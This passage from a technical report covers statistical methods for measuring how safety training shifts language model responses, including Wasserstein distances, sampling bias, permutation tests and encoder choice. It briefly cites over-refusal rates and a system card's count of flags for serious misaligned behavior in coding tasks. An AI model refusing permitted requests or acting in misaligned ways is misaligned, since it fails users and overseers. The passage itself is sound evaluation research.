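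Of the 398 HarmBench prompts in the analysis, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. If training changed the model's behavior only on the direct requests, the average change over all 398 prompts would be half the average change on the direct requests.

An evaluator who still wants a single number has to choose weights for the strata. In this invented example, distances are in steps on the harm scale:

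| Stratum | Distance | Equal weights | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.00 | 33.3% | 0.5% |
| Borderline | 0.60 | 33.3% | 1.5% |
| Benign | 0.01 | 33.3% | 98% |
| Weighted average | | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The second average describes what a typical user would notice, which is almost nothing. It is a poor guide to misuse because people who want dangerous help choose their own prompts and can repeat whichever one works. Publishing the distance for each stratum lets readers apply their own weights.

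Fixed weights also make comparisons fairer. Al Hasan and Biswas noticed that some demographic groups appear more often in toxic prompts than others, which raises the refusal rate for those groups even if a model treats every group alike. They corrected for this by computing each group's refusal rate separately for benign and toxic prompts, then averaging the two rates with the same weights for all groups. The correction changed refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. An evaluator whose prompt set changes between releases can use the same method to avoid mistaking a change in the mix of prompts for a change in the model.

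### Prompts that ask for the other side

Even a well-stratified set of prompts can miss a change if every prompt is neutral, meaning it contains a request but no instructions about how to approach it. The best evidence comes from Dierking and colleagues, who trained models to favor one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other side.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, which reflects tolerance for uncertainty. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, giving 12 runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, a preference-based method called DPO on GPT-4.1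 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1. They kept 1,536 of the questions for testing only, including all those about work and family.

At each stage of training, they measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model prefers the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention a side.
- **Steerability:** how often it follows instructions to answer from a given side. A question counts only if the model follows the instructions for both sides.
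- **Recognition:** how often it can tell which answer belongs to which side, again for both.

The results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the 12 runs, were as follows:

| Stage | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

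One-sided training changed both the model's default behavior and its ability to follow instructions to take the other side. The last two rows show that these changes are separate. The models before and after recognition training differ by only 10 percentage points on neutral prompts, but by about 94 on prompts that ask for the opposing side. An evaluator who used only neutral prompts would conclude that the models were nearly the same.

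The same thing happened in some of the reinforcement learning runs. With one of the strongest KL penalties, the default moved only from 50% to 57%. But when these models answered in their own words, their average score for following instructions fell from 6.28 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means the answer favors neither side. This result is less certain because only 69% of the written answers were valid. The models had also shifted most of their probability to tokens other than the two answer letters, so a distance between full output distributions would have shown a change that the default score did not.

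The answer format also affects the measured distance. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models almost never chose the opposing answer from a list, even when told to. But when asked to write an answer from the opposing side, they still scored 5.12, down from 6.28. A distance measured on multiple-choice questions would therefore overstate how much of this ability the models lost in ordinary conversation.

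The effect was smaller on real survey questions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys, training Llama-3.1 toward the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but it started lower than in the first experiment, which left less room for a drop. The original model also already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the test questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much chance contributed.

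None of this was safety training, and the questions were chosen so that neither answer is wrong. Safety training is supposed to make some instructions ineffective, such as an instruction to ignore the rules, but the model should still follow an instruction to be more careful with children or to discuss drug doses frankly with nurses. A reference set for safety training should therefore include the same requests in several versions: neutral, with a legitimate instruction to be stricter or more open, and with an attempt to get around the rules. These versions need separate strata because a large drop in compliance is good for the last and bad for the others.

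A system prompt can change how well a model handles harmful requests. Without one, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on these requests. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website, Fable 5.1 did better, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%.

### Broad or targeted prompts

A broad set of prompts samples the requests people actually make. It can reveal changes nobody expected. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a model's continuations of Wikipedia text to detect that it had been trained on code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, most broad sets contain few dangerous requests, so they dilute the changes that safety training is meant to produce.

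Targeted sets concentrate on difficult or dangerous requests. Research on models' internal activations suggests that safety fine-tuning acts mainly on unsafe inputs, which is a reason to test on them. But selecting prompts this way can skew the results. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a set also favors the newer model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of requests, independently of each other. On a set containing only the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second only 10% of the time. The distance between them is real for those prompts, but it doesn't mean the second model is better overall.

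To choose between prompt sets, evaluators need evidence on whether shifts on one set predict shifts on another. A researcher could take a few dozen checkpoints from different safety-training runs and measure each one's distance from its starting point on a broad set, a targeted set and a third set with new topics and new kinds of attack. If the targeted distances predicted the checkpoints' ranking on the third set better than the broad distances did, a small targeted set would be enough for most purposes. If neither predicted the third set well, no single number could summarize the effect of training, and evaluators would have to keep reporting many strata.

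The existing evidence is mixed, and it is indirect because none of it uses transport distances. In Dierking and colleagues' study, shifts carried over almost perfectly to new topics. The default reached 99% on questions about work and family, topics absent from training, compared with 100% on new questions about familiar topics. Shifts carried over less well from multiple-choice to written answers. OpenAI generated half of its jailbreak test prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce the training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

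Al Hasan and Biswas found that the difference between two models' refusal rates depends heavily on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of the harmless prompts in BOLD (a set drawn from Wikipedia), 4.22% in XSTest (which pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones), and 11.12% in OR-Bench. Its refusal rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B's on XSTest and 10.3 points higher on OR-Bench. An evaluator could use either of these two sets to tell which model refuses more, but not how much more.

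## Estimating the distance from samples in high dimension

Evaluators see only samples from a model's distribution of responses. The transport distance between two models' samples is usually larger than the distance between their distributions, and in high dimension the excess can be larger than the effect of training. Research on this problem comes from statistics and image generation, not safety training, but the mathematics applies to any vectors, including embedded responses.

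### Why samples overstate the distance

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time, and an evaluator scores each refusal 1 and every other response 0. If the evaluator samples this model twice, the true distance is zero. But the two samples will rarely contain exactly the same share of refusals, and W1 is the gap between the shares. This is the baseline distance, the distance between two independent samples from one model. Its average depends on the sample size:

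| Responses in each sample | Average baseline distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

Adding prompts does not help an evaluator who averages per-prompt distances. With 10,000 prompts like this one and five responses to each, the average is still 0.25. Pooling all 50,000 responses would reduce it to about 0.003, but pooling can hide opposite changes on different prompts.

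The dual definition of W1 explains the excess. For the permitted score that best separates the two full distributions, the difference in average between two samples has an expected value of exactly W1. The W1 between the samples uses whichever score best separates those samples, so it is at least as large as this difference, and its expected value is at least the true W1. Kato and Wang (2026), in *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation*, point out that transport costs are jointly convex in the two distributions, which extends the result to any ground cost. It therefore holds for squared W2, though not always for W2 itself, because the average of the square roots can be below the square root of the average.

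In one dimension, the excess mostly affects small changes. If training raises the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, samples of 20 responses from before and after training will almost always show an increase, and the average W1 between them is almost exactly the true 0.8. In simulations with up to three dimensions, *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) finds an upward bias in both W1 and W2 when the true distance is zero. The bias is far worse in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions that embedded responses often have.

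### How slowly the error shrinks

If responses are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, n samples provide about one for each of n equal cells with sides of length n^(−1/d). Most of the probability then lies roughly n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample, so any transport plan has to move it about that far.

If a distribution in d dimensions has a density, the expected W1 distance between it and a sample of n points shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). If the distribution occupies a bounded region and d is greater than 2, the expected distance also shrinks at least that fast. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Richard Dudley with proving this rate in the 1960s. In 20 dimensions, halving the error takes 2^20 times as many samples, or about a million, so an evaluator with 1,000 responses would need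 about a billion. On a line, where the error usually shrinks as n^(−1/2), the evaluator would need about 4,000.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested this by repeatedly drawing two samples from the same 20-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution. The true distance is zero, but W1 between samples of 10,000 points each was still far above zero. Extrapolating from the trend, they estimated that it would take over 10^20 points to bring W1 down to 0.1, and over 10^40 to reach 0.01. For comparison, two independent points from this distribution are typically about 6.2 apart. Extrapolating over 16 orders of magnitude is very rough, but the required sample would be impractical even if the estimate were billions of times too high.

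Kato and Wang cite a proof that no estimator can beat the n^(−1/d) rate by more than a logarithmic factor across all pairs of distributions in a bounded region. A larger improvement requires either exploiting special structure in the distributions or measuring a different distance.

### Intrinsic dimension

An encoder may produce 1,024 numbers per response, but the responses may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The error then depends on this smaller intrinsic dimension rather than on the length of the vectors. Weed and Bach measure the intrinsic dimension by counting the small balls needed to cover almost all of a distribution. If halving the balls' diameter multiplies their number by about 2^k, the intrinsic dimension is k, and the error from n samples shrinks at roughly n^(−1/k). For k = 5, halving the error takes about 32 times as many samples.

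They also show that the error can shrink quickly at first and more slowly as the sample grows. This might happen with a model that has a few stock refusals. While the sample is small, most of the error comes from estimating how often each type of refusal appears, and this part shrinks as fast as it would for a distribution with only a few outcomes. Once the remaining error is about as large as the variation in wording within each type, it shrinks at the slower rate.

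This reply is correct, but it may not help enough. Stanczuk and colleagues chose 20 dimensions because earlier research estimated the intrinsic dimension of two standard image collections at around 20. Long, varied responses to many prompts could easily have an intrinsic dimension that high.

An evaluator can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the baseline distance itself. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, compute the baseline at two sample sizes, n and αn:

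estimated dimension = ln α / [ln(baseline at n) − ln(baseline at αn)]

If the baseline falls from 0.50 with 100 responses per sample to 0.42 with 400, the estimated dimension is ln 4 / ln(0.50/0.42), or about 8. Halving the baseline would then take 2^8 = 256 times as many responses.

The estimate is reliable only once the baseline has settled into its long-run trend. Block and colleagues found that the baseline had not settled for samples of 32 to 2,048 images of the handwritten digit 7 when they used ordinary straight-line distance. The trend was much clearer when they approximated distances along the surface on which the images lie. They also warn that any scatter around the surface pushes the estimate toward the number of coordinates in each vector as the sample grows.

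### Distributions that are far apart

The rate can also improve when the two distributions are clearly different, as they may be before and after safety training. Kato and Wang show that for W2 in more than four dimensions, with a true distance of at least δ, the error is at most of order

min[n^(−1/d), n^(−2/d) / δ]

The second term is smaller when δ is greater than n^(−1/d), or roughly when the change is larger than the sampling error. For a fixed δ, halving the error in 20 dimensions then takes about 1,000 times as many samples, instead of a million times as many. This is a large improvement, but it still requires too many samples for most evaluations. For W1, the rate in general remains n^(−1/d) even when the distributions are separated.

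A more useful exception is when one of the models is very predictable. If the trained model always gave the same refusal, W1 would be the average distance from the original model's responses to that refusal. The error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) studies the general case, in which the simpler of the two distributions determines how fast the error shrinks. It also describes estimators that approach n^(−1/2) when the distributions have very smooth densities, but they are harder to compute. There is little reason to expect embedded text to have such a smooth density.

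In very high dimension, a varied model's responses may all lie about the same distance r from one another, so the baseline distance between two sets of its responses is close to r. The center of these responses is only about 0.71r from each of them. A second model that always gave the central response would therefore appear closer to the original model than another sample from the original would. Stanczuk and colleagues found this effect with images, where a set of cluster centers was closer to real samples, on average, than other real samples were.

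Subtracting the baseline therefore does not correct the distance. In the example, the measured distance of 0.71r is already right because the second model never varies. The second model's baseline is zero, so subtracting the average of the two baselines would leave only 0.21r. Safety training that replaces varied answers with similar refusals could produce the same kind of error, so an evaluator should report a separate baseline for each model.

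### Faster alternatives

Several other distances need fewer samples because they ignore or blur some of the differences between distributions. The last column of the table gives each one's value when training moves every response by the same vector v:

| Method | Computing cost for n responses per model | How the error shrinks | Value for a shift by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact W1 | n³ log n | n^(−1/d) | length of v |
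| Sinkhorn divergence, squared cost | n² per iteration | n^(−1/2), with a constant that can be enormous | squared length of v |
| Sliced W2 | n log n per direction | between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2) | length of v, divided by √d |
| Gaussian formula for W2 | nd² + d³ | n^(−1/2), once n is well above d | length of v |
| W1 after projection to k dimensions, k ≥ 3 | n³ log n | n^(−1/k) | length of the part of v that the projection keeps |

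**The Sinkhorn divergence.** This starts from entropy-regularized transport, which the Sinkhorn iteration computes. Write OT for the regularized cost and ε for the strength of the regularization (1/λ in the earlier notation). The divergence between P and Q is

S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½ OT(P, P) − ½ OT(Q, Q)

Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) proved in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that the Sinkhorn divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, for a class of ground costs that includes distance and squared distance. Its two subtracted terms compare each sample with itself, which corrects for the regularization but not for sampling error, so two samples from the same model still give a positive value.

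The divergence approaches the ordinary transport cost as ε falls to zero and an MMD as ε grows. With squared distance as the ground cost, the large-ε limit is the squared distance between the two average vectors. With a large ε, the divergence can therefore be close to zero even when partial answers replace an even mix of refusals and full answers. Using unsquared distance avoids this problem.

Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved that the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for smooth ground costs on a bounded region. But their bound includes a factor of e^(κ/ε), where κ depends on the cost and the size of the region, and another that grows as ε^(−d/2). For vectors of length 1 with squared distance, κ is 20, so at ε = 0.01 the first factor alone is e^2000 and the bound is too large to be useful. A second bound, on the gap between regularized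 and exact transport, is about 2.9 in 20 dimensions at the same ε. This is also too large to be useful, because the squared distance between such vectors is at most 4.

In experiments by Genevay and colleagues with two samples spread evenly over a cube, the error shrank at similar rates for every ε of 1 or more, and more slowly for smaller values, especially in high dimension. They suspect that their bound is too pessimistic. An evaluator who uses this method should still report ε and show results for several values.

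The sliced Wasserstein method projects both samples onto a random direction, computes the distance on that line by sorting the points, and repeats this for many directions. Sliced W2 is the square root of the average squared W2 over these directions. Sadhu, Goldfeld and Kato (2021) note in *Limit distribution theory for the smooth 1-Wasserstein distance with applications* that sliced distances converge at the same rate as distances on a line, which is n^(−1/2) for sliced W1. For sliced W2 the rate can be as slow as n^(−1/4), for example when responses form two separate clusters and the samples differ in how many fall into each.

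Sliced W2 shrinks as the vectors get longer. Suppose training adds the vector v to every response:

1. Along a direction θ of length 1, every projected point moves by the same amount, the dot product θ·v. The squared W2 on that line is (θ·v)².
2. The squares of θ's coordinates add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d.
3. Choose axes so that v lies along the first one. Then (θ·v)² is the squared length of v times the first squared coordinate of θ, and it averages the squared length of v divided by d.
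4. Taking the square root gives the length of v divided by √d.

With 1,024 dimensions, the sliced distance is 1/32 of W2. Two encoders whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions would therefore give different sliced distances for the same shift.

Multiplying the sliced distance by √d corrects this for a pure shift. For other changes, the rescaled value is a lower bound on W2, because the same averaging applies to every move in the best transport plan. The bound may be loose, and Sadhu and colleagues call sliced distances a "poor proxy" for the originals. Choosing directions at random also adds error, though for a shift in high dimension, 200 directions give the distance to within about 5%. Max-sliced distances instead use the single direction with the largest gap. This recovers the full length of v, but searching for that direction in a sample also picks up noise.

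**The Gaussian formula.** If both distributions are Gaussian, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

W2² = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)]

For Gaussians in one dimension, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. *Tessellated Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2020) notes that the Gaussian formula avoids the n^(−1/d) rate because it uses only means and covariances. But in 1,024 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate. With fewer responses than dimensions, each sample varies only within its own smaller subspace, so two samples from the same model can appear very different.

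Another limitation is that the formula uses only means and covariances. Suppose responses lie on a scale from −2 (complete refusal) to 2 (full compliance). The original model gives −1 and 1 equally often. The trained model gives 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the formula gives zero. But the best transport plan moves all the probability by one unit, so the true W2 is 1. For distributions that aren't Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on W2. *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples* (2026) reports that, even in one dimension, the value computed from sample means and variances differs substantially from the W2 between the samples.

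**Projection to a few dimensions.** An evaluator can instead keep only k directions and compute the ordinary distance between the projected responses. With three dimensions, halving the error takes eight times as many samples. Projection never increases a distance, so the result is also a lower bound on the true distance, and it misses any change outside the chosen directions. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a projection for comparing two samples. A learned projection can fit noise, so the evaluator should learn it on one half of the prompts and measure the distance on the other half.

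Sadhu and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions. The error then shrinks as n^(−1/2) in every dimension, up to a logarithmic factor, but as with the Sinkhorn divergence, the constant still depends on the dimension. The bound contains a factor of σ^(1−d/2), which is a billion when d = 20 and σ = 0.1. With the same values, the smoothed distance can still differ from W1 by up to 0.89.

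### Tests and confidence bands

A permutation test can work even when the estimated distance is badly biased, because shuffling the model labels gives distances with a similar bias. Maillard and Saumard (2026) explain in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* that a permutation test based on W1 keeps its false alarm rate for any number of shuffles, as long as the original labeling counts as one of them. In simulations reported in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, tests based on W1 and W2 had false alarm rates between 4.2% and 4.8%, close to the usual 5% target.

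The test's power still depends on the dimension. Maillard and Saumard show that the smallest change the test can reliably detect shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−1/2) in one dimension, but only as n^(−1/d) in the worst case in d ≥ 3 dimensions. If the responses lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the test automatically gains power.

Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional two-sample testing*, found a more severe failure in the rank energy test, which transports the pooled responses to a fixed reference distribution and uses each response's destination as its rank. They gave the test 20 points per sample in up to 2,048 dimensions. When the distributions differed by a shift, the test's power fell rapidly as the dimension grew. When one distribution had twice the variance of the other, the power almost never exceeded the test's 5% false alarm rate. In very high dimension,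 all the possible assignments to the reference points are nearly equally good, so the best one is essentially random.

Similar arithmetic shows a risk for W2, although this result doesn't apply directly to W1 between the two samples, which needs no reference distribution. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 in one model and 2 in the other. Per dimension, the squared distance between two points is about 2 within the first model, 4 within the second and 3 between them. Shuffling the labels lets the transport plan match points within each model, but the average squared distance is still (2 + 4)/2 = 3, so a test based on W2 can detect almost no difference. With unsquared distances, matches within models average (√2 + √4)/2 ≈ 1.71 and matches between models average √3 ≈ 1.73. This small gap becomes detectable as the dimension grows. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that unsquared distance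 helped the rank test detect a difference in variance, once they had also chosen a more varied reference distribution. These results are a reason to prefer W1 for tests on long vectors.

Arenas-Velilla, Munk and Rodríguez (2026), in *Distributional Convergence of Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport and Statistical Applications*, constructed confidence bands for the curve that gives, for each distance, the share of probability that an entropy-regularized transport plan moves less than that distance. They proved a limit theorem for the whole curve and showed that the bootstrap, which recomputes the curve on data resampled with replacement, gives valid bands in large samples. In a simulation with one starting cluster and three destination clusters, the 95% band extended 13 percentage points on either side of the curve with 100 observations per sample, and 4 percentage points with 1,000.

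An evaluator could use such a curve to report that, for example, 60% of the probability barely moved and 40% moved a long way, which a single average would not show. However, the bands apply to the regularized plan at a fixed ε, and the proof assumes independent points. Several responses to one prompt are not independent draws from the pooled distribution, so the bands would need adjusting.

### A procedure

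For a before-and-after comparison, an evaluator could combine these results as follows:

1. **Sample.** Draw the same number of responses from each model for every prompt, twice over, so that each model has two independent samples.
2. **Measure the distance.** Compute W1 between one sample from each model, prompt by prompt, and average the results.
3. **Measure the baselines.** Compute the same average between the original model's two samples, and again between the trained model's two samples.
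4. **Test.** For each prompt, pool the responses used in step 2, randomly reassign the model labels in equal numbers, and recompute the average. After, say, 999 shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / 1,000.
5. **Compute an interval.** Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each prompt together, and recompute the average. After 1,000 repetitions, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
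6. **Repeat with more responses per prompt.** Check whether the distance and the baselines are still falling.

The test has to swap labels within prompts because responses to different prompts are not interchangeable. If the evaluator shuffled the whole pool, one group might get most of the chemistry responses and the other most of the hacking responses. The shuffled distances would then be too large, and the test could miss a real change. Each sample also needs at least two responses per prompt, because with only one from each model, swapping the labels leaves the per-prompt distance unchanged and the p-value is always 1.

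The interval reflects only the choice of prompts and does not correct the upward bias. For the unchanged model that refuses half the time, 10,000 prompts with five responses each would give an interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.25, even though the true distance is zero. An evaluator who looked only at the interval would conclude that the model had changed.

The baselines do provide limits on the true W1. On average,

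measured distance − both baselines ≤ true distance ≤ measured distance

The upper limit comes from the bias result at the start of this section. The lower limit uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the measured distance is at most the true distance plus the distance from each sample to its own model's full distribution. On average, each of these two added distances is at most that model's baseline.

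In this invented example, the evaluator has a single prompt and increases the number of responses:

| Responses per sample | Distance between models | Original model's baseline | Trained model's baseline | Limits on the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| 1,600 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.62 |

The distance is well above both baselines at every sample size, which suggests a real change, and the permutation test can confirm it. The size of the change remains very uncertain even with 1,600 responses, and the distance and both baselines are still falling. If the evaluator scored the same responses only as refusals or non-refusals, neither baseline would average more than about 0.014, and the upper and lower limits on the change in the refusal rate would be less than 3 percentage points apart.

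## How the choice of text embedding changes the result

Unlike harm ratings and survey answers, free text has no natural order, so its ground cost comes from an encoder. The choice of encoder determines which changes count as large.

### Three responses and two encoders

Suppose a model can answer a harmful request with a polite refusal, a curt refusal or full compliance. Two encoders put these responses at different distances from each other:

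| Pair of responses | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal and curt refusal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Polite refusal and compliance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Curt refusal and compliance | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Encoder A might respond mostly to tone and length, so it would place a polite refusal closer to a helpful answer than to a bare "No". The polite refusal and the helpful answer are both fairly long, friendly and about the topic of the request, and the bare "No" is none of these. Encoder B responds mostly to whether the user gets help, so it would place the polite refusal closer to the bare "No".

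The original model always refuses politely. One update makes it refuse curtly 30% of the time, and another makes it comply 30% of the time. W1 is the share that moves times the distance it moves:

| Update | W1 with encoder A | W1 with encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of refusals become curt | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 30% of refusals become compliance | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The change of tone looks four times as large as the loss of refusal with encoder A, but only a quarter as large with encoder B. Even a model that complied every time would score only 0.20 with encoder A, less than the model that became a little ruder. Collecting more responses would not change either result, because both are exact.

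Real models differ in this way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts models' refusals by the reason given. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. The models that mostly refused without a reason were older and often used a template, which may reflect cruder safety training. A developer that modernized its safety training could therefore change the style of nearly every refusal without changing which requests the model refuses.

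### From a text to a vector

Most language models are transformers, networks that compute a vector, called a hidden state, at every token of a text. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of representing a text by its hidden states.

The simplest way to embed a text is to keep only the hidden state of its last token. In a causal model such as GPT-2, each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole text. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, no two texts share a last state. But the last states of two different texts can be nearly identical, and in practice the last few words affect the last state far more than the rest.

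Averaging the states gives every token the same weight but loses how the states are spread around their average. If half of a text's states are at −1 and half are at 1, their average is 0, the same as for a text whose states are all at 0.

The third option is to keep all the states as a cloud of points. A cloud preserves the spread of the states but drops their order, so word order matters only through its effect on the states. Kornhardt and colleagues like that "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat" stay close together. This is less desirable in safety work, since pouring acid into water is standard laboratory practice but pouring water into acid is dangerous. Small edits also have less effect in long texts. One wrong digit in a 500-token answer directly changes 0.2% of the cloud, though it may also change the states around it.

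If an encoder gives two different texts the same vector, no distance computed from the vectors can detect a change from one to the other. Truncation can easily cause this. If an encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, two answers that open with the same 256 tokens of warnings get the same vector, even if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions.

W1 also depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten multiplies W1 by ten, so a distance of 0.3 from one encoder may reflect a bigger change than a distance of 3 from another. Scaling all vectors to length 1 caps the distance at 2 but doesn't solve the problem, because distances between texts may cover most of that range with one encoder and only a small part of it with another.

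### What MAUVE misses

Much of the evidence on encoders comes from research on MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-generated text with human text. It works as follows:

1. Represent each text by its last hidden state in GPT-2.
2. Pool the vectors from both sources and sort them into clusters, by default one for every ten texts. Each source now has a distribution over clusters.
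3. Mix the two distributions in various proportions, and compute the KL divergence of each one from each mixture.
4. Combine these divergences into a curve and take the area under it. The area is 1 if the distributions match and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

Like a transport distance, MAUVE depends on the encoder in step 1. It is not itself a transport distance because it does not use the distances between clusters.

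He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested this by damaging good text on purpose. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of about 256 tokens, replaced ten tokens in a row with random ones, and compared the results with 1,000 other passages. They also swapped GPT-2 for RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two models that read text in both directions:

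| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | With RoBERTa | With ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

When MAUVE used GPT-2 embeddings, ten tokens of gibberish at the start of a text barely lowered the score, while the same gibberish at the end reduced it almost to zero. This makes GPT-2 a poor choice for measuring safety training in models that answer immediately, because the training changes their opening words most. If an update only added a warning to the start of each answer, MAUVE with GPT-2 might detect almost no change.

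Comparing the scores with human judgments would not have exposed the problem. He et al. ranked eight text generators by MAUVE and by how human-like people found their output. The rank correlation was 0.952 with GPT-2 and 0.929 with RoBERTa, so MAUVE matched human judgments slightly better with GPT-2, the encoder with the worse blind spot. ELECTRA gave the highest correlation, 0.976, and was the only one of the three whose score fell steadily as the researchers put more sentences in the wrong order. It was also very sensitive to missing articles and prepositions, which hardly matter for safety.

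An embedding might miss negation, because "I can help" and "I can't help" share nearly all their words. He et al. tested metrics by negating a growing share of sentences, and they list no failure on this test among the blind spots they found. But a metric passed if its score kept falling as they negated more sentences, even if it fell only slightly.

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) examines why MAUVE agrees with human judgments. MAUVE's inventors credited the divergence in steps 3 and 4. Pimentel and colleagues kept the clusters but replaced that divergence with four simpler ones, including KL in both directions and Jensen-Shannon. The simpler divergences worked about as well, and two worked slightly better. When they estimated probabilities of whole texts instead of clusters, agreement with human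 judgments fell for all five divergences.

The clusters don't approximate the underlying probabilities well, either. Among texts GPT-2 generated, those in common clusters tended to have lower probability under the model. Clustering seems to help because it discards details that people don't care about.

It can be hard to predict which details of a text an embedding discards. Pimentel and colleagues removed every "a", "an" and "the" from human-written texts, and the measured divergence hardly changed. The edited texts still scored better than GPT-2's writing on all five cluster-based divergences. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words a much larger one. The order of these effects was the same for all five divergences, which suggests that the embedding and clustering mattered more than the formula, though none of the five was a transport distance.

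Clusters can also miss a distinction that the vectors contain. Clusters built from general web text separated positive from negative reviews, but the researchers could separate topics or authors only with clusters built from texts that differed in that respect. An evaluator who wants clusters to separate refusals from compliance should therefore build them from responses that include plenty of both.

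### SOL: comparing clouds of token states

Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) to avoid both the last-state representation and the clusters. It represents each text as a cloud of token states, so a set of texts becomes a distribution over clouds. One could compute a transport distance between each cloud in one set and each cloud in the other, then use these distances as the ground cost for transport between the sets. With 5,000 texts in each set, that would require solving 25 million transport problems before the main one.

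SOL instead slices twice, extending the sliced Wasserstein distance:

1. Pick a random direction and project every token state onto it. Each text is now a list of numbers.
2. Sort each list from lowest to highest.
3. Pick a random smooth curve of weights, multiply the sorted numbers by it and average. Each text is now a single number.
4. Compute the squared W2 between the two sets' numbers, which again only takes sorting.
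5. Repeat for many directions and curves, average the results and take the square root. Multiplying by the square root of the vectors' length undoes the shrinkage that slicing causes.

The weights in step 3 let SOL distinguish texts whose states have the same average. For example, one text might have half its states at −1 and half at 1, while another has all its states at 0. Equal weights give 0 for both texts. A weight of −1 on the lower half of the states and 1 on the upper half gives 1 for the first text and 0 for the second.

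Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only when two finite, equally weighted sets of texts are the same. The proof assumes that no two texts share a last state, and that the random curves can come arbitrarily close to any shape. The key step is to show that two different texts cannot have the same cloud:

1. In a causal model, the state at each token is the last state of the text up to that point. By assumption these all differ, so a text of n tokens has a cloud of n distinct points.
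2. If two texts have the same cloud, they have the same number of tokens.
3. The last state of the first text must then appear somewhere in the second text's cloud, as the last state of some opening part of the second text. By assumption, that part is identical to the first text. Since it has n tokens, it is the whole second text.

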